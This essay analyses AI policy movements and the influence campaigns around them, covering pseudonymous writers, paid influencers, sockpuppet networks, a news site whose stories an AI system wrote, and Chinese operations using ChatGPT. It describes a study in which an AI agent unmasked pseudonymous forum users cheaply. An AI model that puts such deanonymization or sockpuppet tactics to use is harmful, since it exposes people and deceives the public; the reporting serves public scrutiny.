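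Officials make the problem worse when they amplify such accounts. In an investigation for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Czopek (2025) traced the X account Amuse to a business consultant in Dallas, who had withheld his name, claiming that activists would target him. The account regularly posted falsehoods and had 603,000 followers, including the White House press secretary and the health secretary. In February 2025 Elon Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, reposted the account's attack on a federal judge two hours before appearing beside the president in the Oval Office. The next month Musk endorsed one of its attacks on a union leader with the word "Yeah", 18 minutes after it was posted.

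Josephine Lukito, who studies political communication at the University of Texas, told Czopek that this lets the official point to apparent "grassroots" support and gives the account legitimacy. Darren Linvill of Clemson University estimated that about 75% of politically active users on X are anonymous, up from 65% four years earlier, so officials who look for agreement there will find plenty of it from anonymous accounts. Sarah Jackson of the University of Pennsylvania cautioned that researchers have found most anonymous accounts serve protective or harmless purposes.

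Amuse did not write mainly about AI, but the same lesson applies to accounts that do. An official who reposts a claim from an unnamed account attaches their own name to it, and voters and reporters can hold the official to it. Andreessen did something similar for Jezos and Bayeslord when he recommended them to his readers, although as a private citizen he did not answer to voters.

### Do real names improve conduct?

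Governments and websites have tried to make people behave better by requiring real names, with mixed results. South Korea passed the broadest rule, which from 2007 required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted a comment. The share of comments that were malicious fell only from 13.9% to 13.0% in the first year, according to the country's communications regulator. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular sites, which showed the danger of collecting such data. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012, partly because it had achieved so little.

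Studies of single sites disagree on whether anonymous commenters are more abusive. Arthur Santana, a journalism researcher, compared comments about immigration on American newspaper sites. On sites that allowed anonymity, 53% of comments were uncivil, compared with 29% on sites that required names. Anonymity may not explain the whole difference, because the newspapers also had different readers and moderators, and people who wanted to be abusive could choose the sites that allowed anonymity. Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on a German website and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than those who did not. The researchers suggested that people who believe they are defending a moral standard want credit for it, a description that fits much of the quarrel over AI.

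The most useful evidence comes from the Huffington Post, which changed its commenting rules twice while keeping broadly the same audience. At first people could open as many accounts as they liked. The site then required verified accounts but still allowed pseudonyms, and later it moved comments to Facebook, where users' real names appeared. Alfred Moore and his colleagues scored about 45 million comments for signs of reasoning, such as words that link causes to effects. Scores rose sharply after the site began verifying accounts and fell after the move to Facebook, though they stayed above their original level. Other things changed over the same period, including the software, so real names may not fully explain the drop.

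These studies suggest that lasting pseudonyms work better than their critics allow, but they measured tone and reasoning in ordinary readers' comments. A writer with a financial interest can still hide it in a polite, well-argued post. The Huffington Post's middle period suggests a compromise in which someone trustworthy knows who the writer is but the public does not. An editor could check a writer's employer and investments and print them beside the pseudonym. California's SB 53 applies a similar idea to employees. It requires large developers to give staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, and it protects those who take evidence of catastrophic risk to the authorities.

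### How long a pseudonym can last

Scholars argued for more than a century about whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of the *Federalist Papers*. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace settled most of the dispute by counting common words such as "upon", which Hamilton used far more often than Madison. The work took them years, even with only two possible authors, and they attributed all twelve essays to Madison.

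AI has made it cheap to identify the people behind pseudonyms. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) selected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI model summarised each person's posts into a profile of their career, interests and circumstances, and an AI agent searched the web for a match. The agent correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

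Lermen and colleagues point out that their subjects were easier to find than most, because people who link to their own LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. For ethical reasons, they did not try to identify the people behind truly pseudonymous Hacker News accounts, but they did test the agent on interview transcripts from which Anthropic had removed some personal details. It appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who discussed their past research, though the researchers could not confirm the matches with certainty.

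A writer with influence over policy has usually published thousands of posts, and each may hold a clue to the writer's identity. Forbes needed a reporter and a forensic laboratory to identify Verdon in 2023. An angry company or a hostile government could now make a first attempt for a few dollars, so the employees who most need a pseudonym can rely on it less. Matching details from posts probably works worse against people who lie about themselves, because a paid operator playing an invented character reveals few true details. Cheap identification may therefore expose honest writers sooner than fake ones.

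### Names on the way into policy

Most formal routes into American policy require a real name, though federal agencies accept anonymous comments on proposed rules. A private witness before a House committee must submit a CV and disclose relevant federal grants and foreign payments. Lobbying firms must register their clients and list the individual lobbyists. Campaign committees report their donors, and charities report their grants. Some effective altruist funds have let recipients stay anonymous in public reports, but the funds still have to know whom they are paying.

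Yudkowsky and Hanson used their own names from the beginning. Effective altruists signed public pledges and applied for jobs, which required their real names, so they used pseudonyms mainly to post criticism on the forum. Pause activists give their names to legislators, because an MP wants to know that the writer is a constituent, and to the police when they block a door. They show their commitment partly by being willing to be identified.

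E/acc relied on pseudonyms more than the other three. All the accounts that launched it in 2022 used them, and Bayeslord still appeared under that name on the podcast where Verdon discussed being unmasked as Jezos. Brian Chau and Perry Metzger used their real names when they brought e/acc to Washington through Alliance for the Future. Verdon kept his identity secret for about a year and a half and the rationalist Scott Alexander for more than a decade, and neither man gave up his secret by choice.

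People who lobby or testify therefore need to use their real names, but ideas can influence policy even if the writer is pseudonymous. Jezos never had to register as a lobbyist or testify, because investors who already had lobbyists liked his argument. But e/acc became less independent as a result. It had few named people of its own who could meet with committee staff, so the version of acceleration that officials heard came largely from Andreessen Horowitz and other investors.

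## Hidden sponsors and fake accounts

Readers on X are used to arguing with people whose names they don't know, so a fake account attracts little notice. A sponsor with a few hundred accounts can make an unpopular view look common, or use some of them to pose as foolish opponents and then quote them. Officials may be fooled by such accounts, or may be glad to cite them as evidence of public support. A sponsor can also pay people whom readers already trust.

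Critics often use "astroturfing" for four different practices. In undisclosed payment, a real person posts an opinion without saying that someone paid for it. A sockpuppet is an account run by someone who pretends to be an unconnected person. An invented news outlet publishes articles but has no reporters. A foreign bot network is a set of accounts that operators abroad run in bulk while posing as locals.

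A writer who uses a pseudonym may still express sincere opinions. Scott Alexander withheld his surname, but he believed what he wrote, and readers could compare it with years of his earlier posts. A paid influencer may show a real name and face but hide the sponsorship, which is the fact that would most change how readers take the post. Beff Jezos was a mixed case because his pseudonym hid his business interest as well as his name.

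### Payments to real people

On 16 November 2026 the Midas Project, the advocacy group behind the study of the backlash against Coxon, published *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* in Model Republic. Its author, Philip Dowdell, concluded that a marketing firm called Urban Legend had probably paid more than 80 influencers on X to link to articles that mostly favoured the AI industry. The campaigns had run for over a year. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the influencers' combined following at 14 million, but that total probably counts many people more than once, and most followers never see a given post.

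Dowdell's evidence comes from the links, which briefly sent readers through a tracking address before opening the article. The address carried a code for the influencer and the campaign. Links that Wired traced to Urban Legend in 2022 used the same address, and many of the newer ones ended in a tag naming the firm. In its terms, preserved in a 2023 copy of its website code, the firm promised creators a fee for each "conversion", such as a click or a sign-up. One influencer who had shared over a hundred of these links invited followers to become paid influencers too, and posted a referral link to the firm.

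Dowdell found at least two dozen AI campaigns this way. The articles most often attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended the administration's policy on AI chips and China, including Nvidia's sales there. Most posts mentioned no sponsor. One was labelled an advertisement and named Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks.

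Someone may also have paid for the articles. The website Trending Politics had filed four of the five pieces it contributed as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus", but the influencers' posts left out that label. Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, ran an unsigned piece praising Nvidia's sales to China. Urban Legend created its first link to that piece within two and a half hours of its publication.

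The links show that Urban Legend tracked the clicks but don't prove that anyone was paid, so Dowdell calls the payments likely. The clients are harder to identify. Urban Legend, which declined to comment, works for many clients, sometimes with conflicting aims. A single sponsor is unlikely because some campaigns attacked OpenAI while another named a group that OpenAI's president helps to fund.

Similar wording is weaker evidence of hidden sponsorship, because political allies also copy each other's talking points without being paid. In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Johnston (2026) noticed similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of advanced AI chips to China. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* repeats the suspicion that a public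 relations firm called Influenceable was responsible, because several of the accounts appeared to have ties to its earlier campaigns.

Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, had better evidence because an agency tried to recruit her. In May 2026 she reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. According to Obsolete, the agency SM4 ran the campaign for Build American AI. Many creators would accept such terms. In the sting described in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 35% of the TikTok influencers agreed to promote midterm candidates without disclosing the payment.

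Build American AI gathered other supporters more openly. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the group spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements, about a dollar per person, to sign up more than 500,000 people it describes as "grassroots" advocates. These people chose to sign up, so their support was not invented, but clicking on an advertisement is weak evidence that they would write to a legislator.

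### "John Doomer" and the Nvidia defenders

Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project later connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's home, the John Doomer account responded to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". The account also claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and boasted of sending dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centres' cooling systems.

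The lint suggests that the account was a parody, which is not necessarily fraudulent. But some readers would have taken the rifle seriously, and people associated with Leading the Future had blamed real activists' language for the attack on Altman. If the same network was paying for John Doomer, it was helping to create evidence for its own accusation.

Who paid for the accounts is still disputed. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, states outright in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* that the super PAC funded them. It adds that almost all the amplification came from people affiliated with the super PAC, including its leader, Josh Vlasto, and that the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon also shared the content. The reposts show that these people liked the content but don't show that they paid for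 it. Build American AI reportedly admitted in June to hiring a vendor, yet a report from October still called the payer unconfirmed.

Leading the Future wrote of a platform for AI-written news that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge" and said it had ended the relationship. That statement does not settle the matter, because it was about the news platform and was posted weeks before Lorenz and Johnston linked anyone to John Doomer.

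A larger network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit took Nvidia's side, according to Johnston's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, published by Model Republic on 10 November 2026. The accounts posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. From November 2025 they posted thousands of times, mainly against limits on chip exports, and insulted members of Congress from both parties. When the Financial Times published a damaging story about Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six of the accounts defended him in nearly the same words.

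Other signs point to a common operator. About 80% of the accounts listed the United States as their location, but X warned that nearly all of those locations might be inaccurate. One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. The network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests that its operator was a contractor with several clients.

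Johnston traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. If that is correct, it identifies the operator but not the client. Nvidia said it had only recently learned of the accounts and had failed to find their source. Other companies and investors would also gain from looser export rules. The accounts' effect is also uncertain. Their most frequent target, the export control advocate Chris McGuire, received a little over 100 replies from them in a year, or about two a week.

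### A news site without reporters

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode received an email from a reporter called Michael Chen, who wanted written answers for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Chen worked for The Wire by Acutus, a news site that had opened the previous December. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* recounts that Chen had also contacted PauseAI in February, about what he called "escalating anti-AI radicalism". Calvin forwarded his email from Chen to Johnston, who could find no such person.

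Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reports that Acutus had published 94 articles in under four months, with no bylines or named editors. Johnston ran them all through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and only three articles as human work.

Detection programs can be wrong, but the code that Acutus sent to every visitor's browser also showed AI's role in writing its stories. The code contained an editing page with a box for background information that "the AI" would use in writing the story, another for questions its "AI interviewer" should ask, and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Public records of each article showed that people did little. Typically, someone dealt with all the problems flagged by the automated reviewer within 44 seconds and published about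 ten seconds later. The reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision.

The evidence that machines wrote the articles is therefore strong, but the evidence of who paid for them is weaker. Johnston found links to Targeted Victory, a consultancy that he describes as central to Leading the Future's operation. In its statement, Leading the Future conceded that one of its vendors had used the platform but denied knowing about it, and did not reveal who owns Acutus. The site also covered pharmacy reform, franchising and cryptocurrency, so it probably had other customers. PauseAI wrote that the trail appeared to lead back to OpenAI, which goes further than this evidence allows.

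Unlike a fake account, an invented outlet can ask opponents for comment and print their replies in a hostile story. Acutus also offered its articles free to other publishers, and any real newspaper that reprinted one would have put its own name on it.

### The suspected Chinese accounts

In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts involved in influence operations. Only 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reports that these accounts complained about strain on the electricity grid and higher bills, and shared cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense.

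X did not publish how many people saw the posts or what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. It is also unclear whether the 200 accounts belonged to a campaign against data centres or to a larger spam operation that only touched on the subject. Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, raises these questions in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. She notes that Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had essentially no audience.

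That would be normal for such operations. In 2022 Twitter gave outside researchers, including DiResta's team, 705,864 posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's midterm elections. About 84% of the posts had no likes. DiResta argues that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. She has a stake in the argument because she wants to restore the kind of research her institute did before political pressure closed it, but the figures support her.

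Nearly three months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) had given a fuller account, describing two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reports that the operators of one group, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese, asked for posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds, and hid their location with VPNs. OpenAI linked the operators to a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments, and found no sign that the posts had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. DiResta thinks the operation may have partly overlapped with the network that X later found.

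Both companies depend on data centres, so they benefit if the public blames opposition on China. In June the House Energy and Commerce Committee had already asked the FBI and White House advisers to brief it on foreign propaganda against AI development. But in a University of Pennsylvania survey from early August, cited by Axios, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 points in about half a year. Two hundred accounts with almost no readers can't explain a change of that size, or the local votes that followed in November.

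### Sponsorship on the safety side

AI safety groups also pay creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow, which drew 1.8 million views, and paid for another YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million. The videos on ControlAI's own channel had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form gives a budget of $100,000 a month.

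These payments are easier to trace than those in the industry campaigns, because the organisations publicly discuss them and invite applications. The reporting identifies no concealed payment. Sponsorship did not dictate everything the creators said. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone.

Even when a programme's funding is public, viewers may not learn about it. The Frame Fellowship, which trains established creators in Berkeley, requires 60% of what they post during its eight weeks to concern AI's effects on society. Someone who follows a fellow for book recommendations might see several videos on AI and never hear of the requirement. A similar problem arises with Transformer, a newsletter that has published much of the critical reporting on Leading the Future. It belongs to the Tarbell Center for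 AI Journalism, whose donors include funders of AI safety work. The center names its donors, but a reader who sees one article quoted elsewhere has no reason to look them up.

What investigators have found depends partly on where they looked. Johnston studied the September backlash and looked only for attacks on AI safety. Dowdell's method caught every link that Urban Legend tracked, whatever the article argued. Three of the two dozen or more articles it found were cautionary or pro-safety, so someone may have secretly paid to promote that side too. But Urban Legend recruits mainly on the right, and a safety group that wanted hidden help would probably look elsewhere. Pirate Wires searched from the opposite direction and reported only that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews.

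### What American disclosure law covers

No single American law requires people to reveal that someone paid them to argue about policy. Several laws cover neighbouring activities.

| Rule | What it requires | Why it misses most of these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsement guides | A paid endorser must clearly disclose the payment | They concern marketing, and the FTC has little power over most nonprofits |
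| Federal Election Commission (FEC) disclaimers | Political committees, and anyone who pays for an advertisement urging a vote for or against a candidate, must name the payer | Most posts about AI policy mention no candidate |
| Tax rules for advocacy nonprofits | A yearly public return with total spending and the highest-paid contractors | Donors' names stay private, and the return can arrive almost a year after the spending |
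| Lobbying Disclosure Act | People paid to lobby officials directly must register and name their clients | It leaves out campaigns aimed at the public |
| Foreign Agents Registration Act | People who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, company or other principal must register and label their material | Operators abroad can ignore it |

The FTC's guides come closest to covering the Urban Legend campaigns. They define a product broadly enough to include a company or a whole industry, so a paid post praising Nvidia might need a label. A paid post against a chip export bill probably would not need one, although it could be worth more to Nvidia. The guides are only the FTC's interpretation of a general ban on deceptive business practices, so the commission would have to prove deception case by case. Courts also protect political argument more strongly than advertising.

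Election law treats advertisements and paid posts differently. In 2022 the FEC extended its disclaimer rule to advertisements that someone pays to place on another person's website or app. It put off a decision on content that someone pays to promote, and an influencer who posts on their own account pays nobody to place the post. Google also keeps a public archive of political advertisements, which is partly why Koltai could examine more than 300 campaigns by AI super PACs. No comparable archive of paid posts exists.

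Contractors also make sponsorship harder to trace. A super PAC must report what it pays a consultancy but usually not what the consultancy pays its own suppliers. A sponsor may therefore truthfully say it did not know what was done in its name, as Leading the Future said about Acutus, and its public filings will not show otherwise.

The law is strictest when the hidden sponsor is foreign. CJR's *The Battle for the American Mind* (2026) describes how about thirty FBI agents searched the home of Lauren Chen, a conservative influencer in Nashville, in September 2024. The Justice Department charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly sending nearly $10 million through a Tennessee media company to produce videos by well-known American commentators. Several of the commentators said they had not known where the money came from. The charges rested on foreign control and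 money laundering, so an American company that secretly paid for the same videos might have broken no law.

### Proposals for reform

In 2024 the Texas Ethics Commission began requiring influencers to disclose payments for political advertising, after The Texas Tribune reported that Influenceable had recruited young creators to defend the state's attorney general during his impeachment. The rule covers candidates and ballot measures, so it would not have applied to posts about a chip bill in Congress.

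Two long-standing federal proposals have similar limits. The Honest Ads Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar helped introduce in 2017, would require large platforms to keep public files of political advertisements. The DISCLOSE Act would require groups that spend money on elections to name their larger donors, which might identify more of the people behind Build American AI. Neither bill clearly covers paying an influencer for an opinion on export controls. Another proposal, which would have required paid campaigns that urge the public to lobby Congress to register as lobbying, came closer. The Senate voted it down in 2007, partly because opponents feared it would burden ordinary citizens' groups.

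The European Union's rules on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025, go furthest. They cover paid messages designed to influence legislation as well as elections, and they require a label that identifies the sponsor. A pseudonymous writer could comply by naming the sponsor while keeping their own identity private. A real-name rule would expose an employee who uses a pseudonym out of fear, but it would not reveal that a named influencer was paid. Labels depend on honest sponsors or good enforcement, however, and people who run sockpuppet networks are unlikely to label their posts voluntarily. Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, so small campaign groups as well as large companies lost a cheap way to reach the public.

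## How much policy change the movements caused

Between 2023 and 2026, governments did several things that people in these movements had asked for. Officials began testing AI models for dangerous abilities, two American states passed laws requiring safety plans, and a British prime minister called for lasting human control of AI. Other people wanted these things too, and governments had their own reasons, so these outcomes are weak evidence of the movements' influence.

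### Tests of influence

Political scientists find it hard to measure any lobby's influence, because a group that gets what it wanted may just have been lucky. In a 2008 paper on lobbying in the European Union, Andreas Dür compared the usual methods: following a decision through documents and interviews, asking participants which groups had influence, and measuring how close the outcome came to each group's wishes. Each method can mislead, so he recommended combining them. For AI policy, that means asking about four things.

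- **Timing.** Did the group make its demand before officials acted? A late demand rules out influence, but an early one proves little, since somebody has usually asked for any given policy.
- **Tracing.** Can anyone follow wording or people from the group to the decision? California's compulsory safety plans pass this test best.
- **Credit.** Do officials name the group? In December 2025 an MP thanked Joseph Miller and Jonathan Bostock of PauseAI for help in preparing a debate, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2025). A month later the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its help with a speech on superintelligence, as Parallel Parliament (2026) records. Politicians may thank a small group out of courtesy, though, and keep quiet about an unpopular one.
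- **The alternative.** What would have happened without the group? Nobody can observe this. The best substitute is to compare times or places in which the group made the same demand and got a different result.

Earlier research gives some idea of what to expect. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He found that presidents, legislators and the press largely decide which problems get attention, while researchers, civil servants and lobbyists supply most of the proposed solutions. A proposal may wait for years until a crisis or a change of government opens what Kingdon called a policy window. People with a proposal ready then have a large advantage.

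Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues through Congress and federal agencies for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). Policy on more than half of them had not changed after four years. The richer side won only slightly more often than the poorer one, because whoever defends existing policy starts with an advantage. That advantage helps opponents of AI regulation, who usually need only to block new rules.

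In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded from a study of 1,779 proposed policies that business groups and the rich had substantial influence over policy, while average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics replied that the rich and the middle class agree on most issues, which makes their influence hard to separate. On AI, the public often wants more regulation than companies do, so it matters whose preferences influence policy.

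### The reversal in Washington

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI testing on the first day of his second term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then complained that international efforts to govern AI maintained an "atmosphere of fear", and that in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised that its standards would no longer limit innovators.

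In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Britain's AI Security Institute found Mythos substantially better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026).

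By early May the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test theirs, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, and signed a weaker one on 2 June. Under it, companies may choose to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) quotes a clause saying that nothing in its section authorises compulsory licensing. Less than two weeks after the signing, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, which withdrew Mythos and a second model, Fable. Both models were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare.

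Mythos explains the timing of the administration's pivot far better than the movements do. Effective altruists had been asking for tests of frontier models since 2023, but this administration had refused for more than a year, and they gained no new influence over the White House that April. The Week's *AI* attributes the pivot to three changes and lists Mythos first. But the model alone was not enough. Officials had known about it since February, an official told The Daily Beast, and they acted only after Anthropic had announced it and David Sacks, the main opponent of regulation, had left his post in late March.

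The movements' influence is easier to see in the means that officials used. CAISI was the Biden-era institute under a new name. Paul Christiano became its head of AI safety in 2024, and the evaluation team that began in his research centre, and is now METR, had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before OpenAI released it in 2023. So when the administration wanted to examine models before release, it already had an office, a method and companies used to cooperating. Tech Brew noted that much of the new plan had been in the Biden safeguards that Trump undid. This is close to Kingdon's account, in which a crisis opens a window for policy change and specialists have a proposal ready.

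The movements' contribution had limits, since testing a model's hacking skill also draws on the work of security companies and intelligence agencies. The order called for a classified process to measure that skill. Without the movements, a government alarmed by Mythos would still have demanded access, perhaps through the National Security Agency, but it would probably have taken longer and had fewer agreements to build on.

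Rivalries inside the White House shaped the order's form. TechCentral.ie describes Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, and Bessent as a middle camp that wanted companies to show the government new models voluntarily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was among the "AI hawks", who feared misuse and wanted to keep the technology from China. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent also thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was moving too slowly. The order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws, while the agencies with most of the technical expertise got consulting roles.

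The best-documented influence on the order came from people who wanted it to do less. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump in the hours before he cancelled the signing. Musk has denied killing the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", which shows how opponents saw it but not who wrote it. The leaked draft allowed the government 90 days of access, and the final text allowed 30. A source also credited Sacks with keeping the scheme voluntary, but the leaked draft was already voluntary, so the shorter period is the only change that comparing the texts supports.

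Even here, the callers may have been urging Trump to do what he already wanted to do. The source who spoke of "doomers" also said that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks, an investor who had the president's phone number, did not need the arguments of e/acc's pseudonymous writers.

Nobody has traced the export controls to any of the four movements. Axios reported that Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent about the safety of Anthropic's models. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models, so its motives are hard to read. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon put its models to "all lawful use". The controls resembled the licensing of frontier models that effective altruists such as Luke Muehlhauser had proposed in 2023, but officials hostile to effective altruism imposed them through trade law, on the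 company with the closest ties to the movement.

Observers disagree about how much changed. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described federal agencies as joining the "doomers" they had mocked. CSIS argued that accelerationists still controlled policy, because the June order mostly extended tests that the leading companies had already accepted. That is a fair judgement of the order, but it describes the export controls poorly.

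### The British prime minister's call

Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham did not regard AI as a priority when he was about to take office in 2026. But on 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees, that humans must always keep control of AI. He feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human involvement. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's four guardrails: people can intervene when AI goes wrong, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts check them, and the technology serves the public good.

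The movements had asked first. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Burnham to ban superintelligence and use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. ControlAI published their letter. On 28 September, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, called for governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. But the article was responding to a joint statement by heads of state on controlling frontier AI, so Burnham was not the first leader to take up the subject. Burnham says he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda that September, when several groups were pressing him.

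ControlAI drew up the Artificial Superintelligence Bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government rejected the bill, and Burnham's guardrails contain no ban on superintelligence. Their wording is much closer to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report that the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Liam Byrne, had published twelve days earlier. The report covers independent verification, compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems. Byrne told Burnham that his principles echoed it.

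There is a weaker link between the movements and Byrne's report. His inquiry opened in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Burnham also suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies. METR's staff had begun doing so at Anthropic that month.

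Burnham was unusually clear about his sources. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he names the AI Security Institute, the leading companies, including Anthropic, and other national leaders, but no campaign group. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and some people in the companies had told him that "intervention is needed". The next day, he received a letter from the institute. The institute's directors believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

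The institute is partly an indirect result of the movements. It grew out of a 2023 meeting where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak how fast AI was improving, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). All three executives also signed the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, had earlier worked at GovAI. But many of her colleagues came from companies and universities, and Sunak had his own reasons for wanting Britain to lead on AI.

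ControlAI has made its case mainly to backbenchers. In the sixteen months to May 2026, it persuaded 125 members of Britain's parliaments and assemblies to sign its statement, with about three staff briefing them. An EA Forum assessment co-written by lgonza found that roughly half of the politicians ControlAI met signed. Ministers were harder to reach. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, they recorded at least 530 meetings on AI with industry and about one with ControlAI. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the assessment, but these figures are unflattering to ControlAI. The assessment's comparison with the Big Ask, a climate campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, is also sobering. In that campaign, 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion, and Parliament passed a climate law within three and a half years of the launch.

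Burnham would probably have made a similar call without the campaigners. A cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, which appeared to have used AI, had just shown the danger, and in November the national cyber centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined. The campaigners may have helped to put AI on the G20 agenda and to reassure Burnham that MPs of several parties would support him. The call has required little of him so far, since the compact is a proposal and his government has introduced no law on frontier AI.

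### Rival explanations

New capabilities and incidents best explain when both governments acted, but they do not determine what governments do. Washington responded to Mythos with a voluntary scheme and then a sudden ban, while London proposed an international agreement. Officials chose from existing ideas, many of which the safety movements had supplied.

Public anger over data centres and jobs made AI a risk for politicians. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But people who object to higher electricity bills don't necessarily care whether models are tested for hacking skill. CSIS points out that the June order put the administration at odds with voters, who prefer federal regulation by large margins. If public opinion had driven the order, it would have been stronger. Policy is also weaker than voters want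 in Britain, where Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* cites support for regulation as high as 89%. This fits Gilens and Page's earlier finding that average citizens have little independent influence on policy in the US.

Company interests partly explain which ideas survived. California's SB 53 and the June order mostly required or encouraged what leading developers already did, and people at the top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". But effective altruists and rationalists had helped persuade those companies to adopt safety plans and outside testing.

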